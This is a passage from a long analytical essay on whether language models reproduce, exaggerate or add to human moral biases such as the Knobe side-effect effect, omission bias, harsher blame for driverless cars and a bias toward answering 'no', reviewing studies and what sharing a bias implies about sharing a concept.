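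The human figure of 3.15 is also uncertain because it comes from a 2019 experiment by Zucchelli and others in which 22 people judged 20 of the 80 scenarios. Among the 23 healthy people in Starita and colleagues' study, the gap on the same scale was only 2.51. With samples this small, we can't tell whether Gemma-2-9B shows a stronger effect than people. Gemma-2-27B's 6.07 is so much higher that a better human estimate would probably not change the comparison, at least for these stories.

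Fine-tuning made a highly statistically significant difference in every model. But the tests treat the 283 rounds much like 283 participants in a psychology experiment, although Raimondi and colleagues caution that they didn't intend the rounds to simulate separate agents. With enough rounds, almost any difference would become significant, and we would still know no more about other models or scenarios. I am more impressed that the gap grew in all six pairs of models, although these come from only three families.

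### Can a base model use the scale?

Base models' flat ratings don't establish that fine-tuning creates the Knobe effect. These models may treat harm and help differently but be unable to use a 0-to-10 scale properly.

None of the agents in the scenarios wants the side effect, so a model that applied the clinical concept would rate all 80 side effects close to 0. The base models in the table averaged between 3.5 and 4.9 for both harm and help, as we would expect from a model that continues the text with a plausible number, mostly regardless of the story. Every scenario involves a side effect, so the experiment has no easy cases that could test this explanation. If a base model gave the same rating to a man who trips and breaks a window as to one who throws a brick through it, we could learn nothing about the Knobe effect from its flat ratings.

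Base models can do well on tests of knowledge. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B gets 82% on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, and so does the fine-tuned version. But such tests usually compare the probabilities a model gives to ready-made answers, so the model doesn't have to produce a rating. As in the grammar example from Millière and Rathkopf, a base model might give a higher probability to "he intentionally harmed the environment" after the harm story than to "he intentionally helped the environment" after the help story, and still fail to express that difference as a numerical rating.

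Raimondi and colleagues have some evidence from inside the models. They recorded each model's internal state at the end of the prompt, just before it answers, and compared the average state for harmful scenarios with the average for helpful ones. The two averages hardly differed at any stage of processing in the base models, but they differed clearly in the fine-tuned models, mostly in the middle and later stages. If the base models would have answered the two kinds of scenario differently but for trouble with the answer format, we might have expected a bigger difference in their internal states.

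However, a model predicts its next word at the end of the prompt. A base model that doesn't connect the number to the story may not carry information about the harm forward to that point, even if it represented the harm earlier in the text. Any model that understands the stories has to represent the death of babies differently from something good, so the larger difference in fine-tuned models isn't necessarily a bias.

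Even if fine-tuning does create the effect, the experiment doesn't identify which part of it is responsible, because Raimondi and colleagues compared the models only before and after the whole process. They attribute the effect to training meant to align models with human preferences. But learning to follow instructions and use rating scales could produce the same contrast by making a pattern from the original training text visible for the first time.

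### Swapping the inside of the model

Raimondi and colleagues also tried to find where in the model the effect arises and to remove it. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the model's internal state, a long list of numbers for each piece of the text, and passes it on. The state after the last layer determines how probable each possible next word is.

Their method, layer-patching, combines the two versions of a model. The researchers run a scenario through the base model and save its internal state after a certain layer. They then run the same scenario through the fine-tuned model, but replace its state at that layer with the saved one. The fine-tuned model's remaining layers process the saved state and produce a rating. This works because both versions have the same structure, and it doesn't change the weights of either. The researchers repeat the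 procedure for every layer and measure the Knobe effect each time.

Patching the most effective layer reduced the effect from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the bias is located in a specific set of layers and that developers could remove it without retraining the model.

But the patch replaces the whole internal state, not just the part that concerns how bad the outcome is, so it discards everything the fine-tuned model has computed up to that layer. With a patch at the last layer, nearly the whole answer comes from the base model, which showed almost no Knobe effect. Since the researchers tried every layer and reported the smallest effect, they were likely to get a result near zero no matter which layers produced the effect.

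Gemma's base version had a Knobe effect of 0.51, the largest of the three, but its patched version had an effect of only 0.03, so patching didn't simply restore the base model's judgements. The patched model may have become less sensitive to the stories altogether. A model would show zero effect if it judged both kinds of side effect sensibly and without bias, but also if it gave every story the same number.

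The patching shows that the later layers of the fine-tuned model can't produce the effect from the base model's state. They need something that the earlier layers learned during fine-tuning. This could be a moral bias, but it could also be the ability to recognise the prompt as a request to rate this particular story.

To check whether patching damaged the models, Raimondi and colleagues gave them four standard tests, and they report only minor losses of around one percentage point. That is true of the averages, but Mistral's scores on individual tests changed more, with gains and losses that almost cancel out. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, patching lowered its score from 56% to 46%, most of the way back to the base model's 43%. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, fine-tuning had lowered Mistral's score, and patching raised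 it from 53% to 59%, the same as the base model's.

Llama and Gemma also lost between two and four points on MMLU, which took them about four-fifths of the way back to their base versions' scores. Llama supports the researchers most, since its TruthfulQA score fell by less than a point. In Mistral, at least, patching seems to have undone much of the fine-tuning in general, and the Knobe effect disappeared along with it.

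### Newer models

Few researchers have tested the Knobe effect on models released since 2025. Bose completed tests of five classic psychological effects on open models, but the Knobe effect wasn't one of them. The main exception is *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt 12 well-known experiments for language models, including Knobe's stories about the chairman and the lieutenant. It tested ten models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek V3.2. Several of these are small, cheap models, not their makers' strongest.

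Liu and colleagues score a model by the probability that its answers and people's answers support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. They begin with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, a ratio of Λ makes the probability of an effect Λ/(1 + Λ). With p as this probability for people and q as the probability for the model, the score is:

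pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

In the human data for Knobe's lieutenant story, the ratio is about 18, so p is about 0.95. A model that clearly shows the effect has a q close to 1 and also scores about 0.95, while one that gives the same answers to both versions scores below 0.2.

The four models that Liu and colleagues examined more closely averaged 0.97 on Knobe's stories, while single models averaged only 0.40 across all 12 experiments. Those four scored 0.35 on an experiment about trusting a stranger with money, so they weren't simply good at reproducing famous results. Their score on Knobe's stories fell only to 0.92 when the researchers reworded the stories, and was about the same when the researchers replaced the names of people, places and institutions with general descriptions.

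Liu and colleagues also asked two models whether they recognised the source of the stories. DeepSeek V3.2 identified it in every run, while GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, identified it in only 5% of runs. Both scored above 0.99, so a model evidently doesn't need to name Knobe's study to reproduce its result, though it may still have learned the pattern from human writing.

These scores show that the newer models still tend to call harm intentional more often than help, but not by how much, because gaps of 60 and 100 points can both score close to 1. We therefore can't tell from them whether newer models still exaggerate the effect as GPT-4 did.

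The instructions also complicate the comparison with older models. Liu and colleagues tested four versions of each model. They gave one version no role and told the other three to take part in a psychology experiment as a human participant, in some cases with an age, an education or a life story. A model that follows such an instruction predicts how a person would answer, which may differ from how it would answer a question about the chairman without a role. Almeida and colleagues avoided this problem by addressing their models as artificial intelligences, and three of the four models still gave the most lopsided answers possible.

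## Do models copy other moral biases faithfully, exaggerate them, or add their own?

Language models copy some human moral biases, exaggerate others, and add some of their own. Like people, they blame driverless cars more than human drivers. They favor inaction more strongly than people do. They also change some moral verdicts when a researcher rewords the question in ways that hardly affect people.

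Each pattern is different evidence about competence. A bias that is about as strong in a model as in people fits all three readings of the Knobe effect: a shared concept, mimicry and an inherited mistake. An exaggerated bias, like the Knobe effect in GPT-4, shows that the model isn't reproducing the spread of human answers, but it may still have learned from people which answer is more common. For example, a model that always gave the answer favoured by 60% of people would turn a mild human leaning into an absolute one. A bias that people lack must come from something other than a human concept or a human mistake.

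### A stronger preference for doing nothing

People tend to prefer inaction to action even when the outcomes are equal or reversed. Yeung's meta-analysis of 21 samples, *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, found a large effect of 0.80 standard deviations. Psychologists call this preference omission bias, though many philosophers think that doing harm really is worse than allowing it.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Their first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative American sample of 285 people. Thirteen of the dilemmas, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide, set weighing costs and benefits against following a moral rule. The other nine, such as whether to save water in a drought, set self-interest against the common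 good.

The models chose inaction in the moral dilemmas more often than people did. A model that obeyed rules such as "do not kill" would also often refuse to act, but it should favour acting when the rule requires it. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule. In the other nine dilemmas, the models were more altruistic than people, so they did not exaggerate every human tendency.

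Cheung and colleagues found the same preference for inaction in their second and third studies. The second tested 474 people on reworded dilemmas, and the third tested 491 people on everyday problems adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask strangers to judge their behaviour. In both studies, the models also favoured the word "no", a bias that people did not share.

In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had strong biases towards inaction and towards "no", but the base model did not. As with the Knobe effect, a base model may show no bias merely because it can't answer the question properly. But the third version, Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, also lacked the strong biases, so not all fine-tuning produces them. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases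 probably come from fine-tuning for chatbot use, although they compared only one family of models.

Maier told Dolan that the biases came from training the model towards what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. He thinks people's ratings of a model's answers are not enough to detect such biases. Somebody who rates one answer at a time cannot notice that the model would give the opposite advice if the question were reversed.

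### The injured deer

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) reverses questions in this way in 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car, leaving it badly injured and suffering, and you are with a friend who knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend is waiting for your go-ahead, and the question is whether you will give it. In the other, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether you will stop them.

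Someone who wants to end the deer's suffering should answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, and someone who thinks the deer should live should answer the reverse. A model that answers "no" twice leaves the deer to suffer in one version and lets it die in the other. These answers have only inaction in common, so Lee and colleagues count them as omission bias. They count two "yes" answers as a bias towards action.

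The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model chose inaction twice, action twice, or the same outcome both times. The models had to answer immediately, without giving an explanation.

| Model | Inaction twice | Action twice | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
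| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4 | 8.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5 | 1.4 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 8.7 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.5 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0 | 1.8 | 76.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 73.4 |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2 | 2.3 | 72.5 |

A model that answered at random would choose inaction twice in 25% of pairs, action twice in 25%, and the same outcome twice in 50%. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B chose the same outcome less often than chance. In all three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model showed less omission bias, with the biggest drop in Llama, from 49% to 11%. Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost the lowest omission bias, but it chose action twice in 23% of pairs, more than any other model. A model with a low omission bias score can therefore still be biased toward action.

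These figures come from unusually contested dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only the scenarios in which a model gave conflicting answers when told to follow each of five moral theories, including utilitarianism and Kantianism. The eight models in their main experiment had an average omission bias of 30% on these 218 scenarios, compared with about 17% on a random sample from all 657. No people answered the questions, so the benchmark shows that models have the bias but can't show that they have it more strongly than people do.

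A bigger problem is that doing nothing always corresponds to the answer "no". A model with no preference for inaction but a strong tendency to answer "no" would get the same score as one with a real omission bias. Lee and colleagues could separate the two by also asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where doing nothing means answering "yes". Without such questions, it's hard to tell how much of the 55% reflects a moral preference.

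The bias also depends on whether the model reasons first. When Lee and colleagues told the eight models to think step by step before answering, the average share of pairs in which a model chose inaction both times fell from 30% to 14%. The share in which it chose action both times rose from 6% to 14%, so some of the bias only changed direction. When the researchers instead told models to give a tentative answer, imagine the scenario with its default reversed, and then answer the original question, average omission bias rose to 57%, perhaps because the models then defended their first answer.

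### Harsher blame for driverless cars

People tend to blame a driverless car more than a human driver for the same accident. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-4 and, less consistently, in GPT-3.5, based on answers collected in 2023.

The researchers wrote a new story for one of their experiments so that the models couldn't just repeat published answers. In it, a supermarket chain's vehicle goes out of control and kills a pedestrian after swerving to avoid another vehicle that suddenly changed lanes. In one version a person is driving, and in the other the vehicle drives itself. The researchers asked 259 Chinese people to rate from 1 to 10 how much blame the driver, or the automated system and its manufacturer, deserved. They put the same question to each model in 234 separate chats.

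| | Human driver | Driverless car | Difference in points | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.24 | 6.73 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 | 2.92 | 3.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 | 1.03 | 1.31 |

People, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all blamed the driverless car more, but whether the models exaggerated the human pattern depends on the measure. In points, GPT-4's gap was twice as large as people's, and GPT-3.5's was smaller than people's. In standard deviations, GPT-4's gap was five times as large as people's, and GPT-3.5's was more than twice as large. The second measure divides the gap by how much the answers vary. Repeated runs of one model vary much less than different people do, so almost any gap in a model's answers looks very large beside the human one. Points are therefore the fairer comparison, and by that measure only GPT-4 exaggerated the human pattern.

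The extra blame may be justified. The question about the driverless car included its manufacturer, while the other question was only about the driver. A company that sells a car that can't handle wind may well deserve more blame than a driver who loses control in an emergency. Chu and colleagues also think it might be reasonable to hold a new technology to a higher standard.

GPT-4 doesn't seem to reach this verdict in the way people do. Chu and colleagues also gave the models four stories from an earlier American study, in which a pedestrian, a dog or a falling tree causes an accident that the car could hardly have avoided. The Americans had rated the driverless car's action as more harmful and more intentional than the human driver's. GPT-4 rated it as more harmful but less intentional. It usually explained that driverless cars have no intentions, though a model's explanation needn't reveal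 what produced its rating. If people blame the car more because they think it acted more intentionally, GPT-4 must have some other reason.

### When "no" means both yes and no

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example of the bias toward answering "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. You are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. A model can be asked whether you should leave the meeting to help, or whether you should stay in the meeting rather than help. If it answers "no" to both questions, it has advised you both to stay and to leave.

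In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether models tend to agree with survey questions regardless of content, as people often do. Instead, the models leaned towards "no", whether it meant disagreeing or agreeing. In English, replacing neutral options labelled A and B with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

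This leaning can't explain why models call the chairman's harm intentional, because that requires answering "yes". It could help explain why GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 never called his help intentional. To check, a researcher could ask the models whether the chairman helped the environment unintentionally.

The labels on the options can also affect a model's answer more than the moral choice between them. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) gave 50,000 dilemmas to Llama-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023. The dilemmas were based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. When the options were called "Case 1" and "Case 2", the model chose each about half the time. When they were called "(A)" and "(B)", it almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer. The change of labels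 also almost entirely reversed its apparent preferences, such as whether to spare the young or the old.

A model's preference for a label such as "(B)" can look like a moral preference, because the researchers who devised the test generated dilemmas in which different groups of people did not appear equally often under each label. If "(B)" spares old people in most dilemmas, a model that always picks "(B)" will seem to care more about the old. When Oh and Demberg balanced the dilemmas, some models no longer showed a significant preference on several questions. The models did much better, and were less sensitive to wording, when the right choice was obvious.

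### Rewording the trolley problem

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to pull the lever, and 41.5% of its answers were "yes". For o1-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, 99.2% were "yes". The researchers took this as evidence that reasoning makes models more utilitarian, meaning readier to choose whatever saves the most lives.

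*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) found that GPT-4o's answer depended on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4o said "yes" in 14% of 100 runs when the prompt mentioned the trolley problem by name and asked "Should I pull the lever?" When Himmelreich asked instead whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it said "yes" in 99%.

This apparent reversal is mostly not a real one. With the original prompt, GPT-4o refused to answer or gave no clear answer in 69% of runs, and it said "no" in only 17%. The two questions also differ in meaning, since an act can be permissible without being what one should do. A third prompt provides better evidence. It described the situation in full and still asked whether to pull the lever, and GPT-4o said "yes" every time. The wording seems to have affected whether GPT-4o answered more than its judgment about pulling the lever.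 Even with an identical prompt, the share of "yes" answers fell from 30% to 14% within nine days.

GPT-4o-mini provides a clearer example of a bias that people lack. It kept answering "yes" even when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its "yes" can't be good evidence of any moral view.

In the same experiment, models do share a pattern with people. In the footbridge version of the problem, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. People are less willing to push the man than to pull the lever, although both acts sacrifice one person to save five. *A moral Turing test* reports a similar difference in two early versions of GPT-3.5. When Himmelreich described the situations in full, GPT-4o always endorsed pulling the lever and never endorsed pushing the man. OpenAI's o3, a newer reasoning model, endorsed pulling the lever in 94%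 of runs and pushing the man in 43%.

### Newer models

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, on twenty moral dilemmas. A model that says "no" when asked whether it approves of something may be biased toward the word "no", toward that option's position in the list, or toward rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these biases by asking about both approval and opposition, listing the options in both orders, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels.

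The influences varied from model to model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest overall yes-no bias, which came almost entirely from the words and their positions. GPT-5.6-Luna looked nearly unbiased when Huang only reversed the question, with a score of −0.08, where 0 means no bias. But its bias toward one kind of verdict, whatever word expressed it, was 0.42. The simpler test did not detect this because other influences cancelled it out.

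Letting a model reason usually reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall score moved 0.70 closer to zero. With the most reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost stopped favouring options by position but still favoured them by word. Huang also found that asking for a little reasoning often produced none, so a study can wrongly report that a model reasoned.

The bias was strongest when a model was almost undecided and faded when it clearly favoured one side. Huang then collected free-form answers about what the models would do, and two other models classified them. Of 23,035 responses, 97.5% committed to a course of action according to both classifiers. The answers also matched the models' ratings on a graded scale, with a typical correlation of 0.87. Newer models therefore seem to have fairly stable views on these dilemmas, which a forced "yes" or "no" can distort,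 so the bias looks more like a failure of performance than of competence.

### One match does not predict the next

The evidence suggests that models don't have a general tendency to judge as people do. If they did, a model that matched people on one bias would usually match them on others. But GPT-4 shares people's harsher blame for driverless cars and not their view of what those cars do intentionally. The models Cheung and colleagues tested preferred inaction, as people do, but responded differently from people to the word "no".

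The biases also don't change together as models grow. The Knobe effect became stronger with size in Google's Gemma 2 models, while omission bias became weaker with size in the later Gemma 3 models. The comparison is rough because the models belong to different generations and the omission bias scores include any general tendency to answer "no". But it gives no sign that larger models are consistently more human-like or consistently less biased.

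Even results for a single bias may not carry over from one set of dilemmas to another. Cheung and colleagues found that GPT-4o and other models were more inclined to inaction than people, but in Lee and colleagues' scenarios GPT-4o chose to act both times slightly more often than it chose not to act both times. A researcher who has found the Knobe effect in a model still has to test its judgments in other dilemmas, such as those about driverless cars, injured deer or roommates in trouble.

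## Does sharing a human bias show that a model shares the human concept?

When two pupils both get a sum right, their teacher learns little about how either of them did it. When both write down the same strange wrong number, the teacher suspects a connection. The best argument that a model with the Knobe effect shares our concept of acting intentionally relies on the same thought:

1. Many different processes lead to a correct answer.
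2. Few processes lead to the same odd answer, because there are so many ways to go wrong.
3. So when two systems give the same odd answers, they probably use the same process.
4. People's answers about the chairman are odd in this way, and they come from people's concept of acting intentionally.
5. Some language models give the same answers, so they probably have the same concept.

The argument requires only that a system without our concept would be unlikely to answer as people do. The answers don't have to be wrong, so someone who thinks the 82% in the park were right can use it too.

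Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, recommend this kind of reasoning for both animals and machines. Many mental processes can produce the same behaviour, so they advise researchers to look for characteristic errors and biases rather than focus on whether the subject succeeds. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) makes a similar point about programs that recognise images. People and programs both identify most pictures correctly, so their agreement on those pictures is poor evidence of how either identifies them, and their few errors are the most informative.

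Errors can also reveal a difference between models and people. In *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2024), GPT-4o had to identify mental states from pictures of faces, some of them upside down. When it was wrong, it chose the same wrong options far more consistently than people did, a difference that can't be seen by counting correct answers.

### What children and pigeons get wrong

Young children say "keeped", "stealed" and "hitted". They rarely hear these words from adults, so they must have learned something general about the past tense. Psychologists still disagree about what children learn. Some think children apply a rule, "add -ed". Others think children rely on similar words, and say "stealed" because "steal" sounds like "peel" and "heal".

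The famous error had ruled out simple copying, but it could not show whether children follow a rule or go by similarity to verbs they know. Blything, Ambridge and Lieven (2018), in *Children's Acquisition of the English Past‐Tense*, tried to settle this with invented verbs. They showed 72 children, aged three to ten, cartoons of animals doing odd things. The experimenter would say, for example, that the duck likes to "bredge", and the child had to say what it did yesterday. The more an invented verb sounded like existing regular verbs, the more likely the children were to add "-ed". This favours similarity, because a rule would apply to every verb alike.

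Researchers use errors in the same way with animals. In *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, Bastos and Taylor (2020) describe pigeons that learned to choose pictures of one, two and three shapes in ascending order, and could then order pictures of up to nine shapes. The pigeons ordered two numbers more quickly and accurately when the numbers were further apart. A bird that had only memorised each picture should not find two and eight easier to order than five and six. Bastos and Taylor therefore take the pattern as a sign that pigeons represent numbers on an ordered scale.

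A shared bias can also change our view of people. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* (Zentall, 2023) reviews evidence that pigeons, like people, persist with a failing project because of what they have already put into it, and make losing choices much as gamblers do. Zentall concludes that these human habits may have simpler causes than culture or sophisticated thought. Someone who finds the Knobe effect in a language model could likewise conclude that people's answers about the chairman come from simple associations, rather than conclude that the model has a sophisticated concept.

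In all these cases, the subjects had little or no opportunity to copy the error. Parents don't teach "keeped", and pigeons can't learn about gambling from text. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022), children also misjudged the same blurry or noisy images as adults, although nobody had told them which images adults get wrong. The neural networks of the time misjudged different images.

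A language model, by contrast, has learned from a great deal of human writing about who did what on purpose, probably including articles about the Knobe effect itself. A teacher who finds the same strange number on two exam papers usually suspects that one pupil copied from the other. Similarly, a model that shows the same bias as people is more likely to be reproducing a pattern from their writing than to share their concept of acting on purpose.

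### The argument in numbers

The strength of a shared error as evidence that a model has the human concept depends on how likely the error would be without that concept. Suppose a model either has the concept of acting intentionally or only imitates human text. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Say the probability that a model has the concept is 0.2 before we test it. If it has the concept, it shows the Knobe effect with probability 0.9. If it only imitates, it shows the effect with probability 0.85, because the pattern is so common in what people write. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have the concept, and 180 of these show the effect. The other 800 imitate, and 680 of them show it too. So the probability that a model with the Knobe effect has the concept is:

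180 / (180 + 680) ≈ 0.21

The test raises our probability from 0.20 to 0.21. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.06 (0.9 divided by 0.85), so the result is almost equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true. A starting probability of 0.5 would rise only to 0.51.

Now suppose that researchers find a new kind of case, one in which people show the effect but the training text offers little to copy. A model with the concept still shows the effect with probability 0.9, but an imitator does so with probability only 0.3. Starting again from 0.2, we get:

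180 / (180 + 240) ≈ 0.43

The likelihood ratio is now 3. After one such result, imitation is still more likely, but a second would raise the probability that the model shares the concept to 0.69, and a third would raise it to 0.87. These figures hold only if the cases are independent. Three versions of the chairman story with different companies would provide little more evidence than one.

Rakoczy, Behne and colleagues (2015), in *The Side-Effect Effect in Children Is Robust*, found that young children show the Knobe effect even when the side effect is neither morally good nor bad. A model with the children's concept should therefore also judge that someone who knowingly breaks a rule does so intentionally, even if the rule belongs to a game the researcher has just made up.

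The figure of 0.85 may be too high for an imitator, because models trained on human text don't automatically make human mistakes. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave twelve reasoning problems, most of them famous for misleading people, to seven models from 2023, and asked each model every problem ten times. GPT-3.5 made the typical human error in 22% of its answers and some other error in 44%. GPT-4 made the human error in only 4% and some other error in 15%.

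But writing about these problems usually includes the right answer as well as the human error, so an imitator could learn either. The chairman case has no agreed right answer, and ordinary writing reflects how people normally use "intentionally", so an imitator is more likely to pick up the human pattern there.

The base models in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* are a bigger problem for the 0.85 figure. They barely showed the Knobe effect, but they should have shown it clearly if imitating text makes it so likely. This looks like a reason to lower the figure, which would make the effect stronger evidence that a model shares the human concept.

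A model that had learned the concept from text should have shown the effect before fine-tuning, and so should a model that had only learned to imitate human answers. The flat ratings therefore count against both explanations, and their value as evidence depends on how much more they count against one than the other. Fine-tuning on human preferences also gives a model more to imitate.

### What it takes to have a concept

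The calculation assumes that having the concept is different from imitating it. Whether it is depends on what having a concept involves, which philosophers disagree about.

In a simple example, Ana waters the plants on her balcony, and the water soaks her neighbour's washing below. In the first version, soaking the washing is her aim, because she is angry with the neighbour. In the second, it is a side effect that she foresees but doesn't care about, since she only wants to water the plants. In the third, it is an accident, because the watering can slips out of her hand and she has no idea that the washing is there.

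**Using the word and drawing the right inferences.** According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Piantadosi and Hill hold that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody perceives justice or a prime number, but we understand them by knowing what they imply and what implies them. A language model could learn such relations from text alone.

On this view, a model has the concept of acting intentionally if it can tell the three versions of Ana's story apart and draw the right conclusions from each. If the neighbour had taken the washing in, an angry Ana would have had no reason to water the plants, but an indifferent Ana would have watered them anyway. Only the Ana who dropped the can could honestly say she didn't know the washing would get wet. The Knobe effect concerns only the version in which she foresees the result and doesn't care. A model could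 show the effect and still lack the concept if, for instance, it also called the accident intentional because wet washing is bad.

We rarely test a person's understanding of a concept thoroughly, and *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why we don't need to. People misunderstand a concept in only a few, predictable ways, so a handful of well-chosen questions can rule out every likely misunderstanding. For example, if someone can define a haiku, we assume they can recognise one. The same questions are a valid test of a language model only if the ways it could misunderstand the concept are the same as ours.

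Models that can define a concept often fail to apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. But even when a model's definition was right, it failed 40% of the tasks that asked it to produce or edit an example. When it had to say whether an example fitted the concept, it was wrong more than a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. GPT-4o, for example, explained a rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

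The newest of these models dates from early 2025, and current ones may well do better. We would still have to test them, because although a person who answers the chairman questions in the usual way can almost certainly tell an accident from a plan, we can't assume the same of a model.

Others would ask whether the model internally represents the difference between Ana's aim, what she foresees and what happens by accident, and whether it uses that representation to reach its answer.

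Finding information in a model's internal state doesn't show that the model uses it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare the problem to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, we might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but the pond doesn't represent the word. Similarly, a researcher may be able to decode from a model's internal state whether Ana had an accident, even if the model doesn't use that information.

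Researchers have to intervene to find out whether a model's judgments depend on the part of its internal state that seems to mark an event as an accident. They could have the model read about Ana's accident and change only that part. If the judgments do depend on it, the model should start to say that Ana soaked the washing intentionally, blame her more, and expect her to be less surprised. The layer-patching experiment was much cruder, because it replaced the whole internal state at once.

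Researchers have done something similar with beliefs, using models' internal states to decode what the characters in a story believe, and altering those states to change the models' answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes this evidence as sparse, partly because collecting it requires access to a model's internal workings, which mostly limits the research to small models and narrow tasks. On this view, the Knobe effect is at most a reason to start looking for this kind of internal evidence.

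A third view, which owes much to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system has a concept if treating it as having that concept is the best way to make sense of its behaviour. On this view, the system's internal workings matter only insofar as they affect what it does or would do.

We would then compare interpretations of the model's answers about Ana. It may have our concept of acting intentionally, or it may simply label anything bad as intentional. If the model labels the soaking of the washing as intentional in all three versions, the second, simpler interpretation predicts its answers better. If it distinguishes the accident from the other two versions, and its answer about the indifferent Ana changes when the water revives the neighbour's dying plants, we start to have reason to credit it with our concept. If its answers change whenever we reword the question, as some models'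 answers to other moral questions do, no interpretation will predict them well.

This makes it harder to say what mere imitation would be. If having the concept is only a matter of giving the right answers, an imitator that gave them in every possible case would have the concept. Someone who requires the right internal representation would say that even a perfect imitator could lack it. But both would expect most real imitators to fail somewhere, so for them, as for those who look to inferences, the useful evidence comes from cases that an imitator is likely to get wrong.

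### Different processes, same answers

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object to any inference from human-like answers to a human process. They call this the ascription fallacy, in which we explain a machine's output with the theory that explains ours because the two outputs are the same. Their framework for assessing such claims, LAPITHS, scores how well a system matches human behaviour, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how closely its workings match a theory of human thinking.

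Da Pelo and colleagues' main example is Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. They examined how it plays a game in which the player chooses one of two spaceships each round. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens, who may have treasure.

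A good planner who finds treasure after an unusual flight will switch ships, because the other ship is more likely to return to that planet. A player who goes by habit will stick with the ship that led to the treasure. People mix the two strategies in different proportions. Centaur reproduced this mixture, including the departures from the best strategy, so it scored 1 out of 1 for error patterns, but it scored only 0.17 for its structure.

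Centaur's low score is weaker evidence against its sharing human concepts than it may seem. Da Pelo and colleagues gave yes-or-no marks for four features of a standard theory of how people play the game. Centaur passed only one, keeping information available between the two choices. It failed the test of learning from each reward because its weights stay fixed while it plays, although it can still adjust its choices to the earlier rounds in its prompt. It failed another because its memory is not as limited as ours, but someone could lack that limit and still share our concepts.

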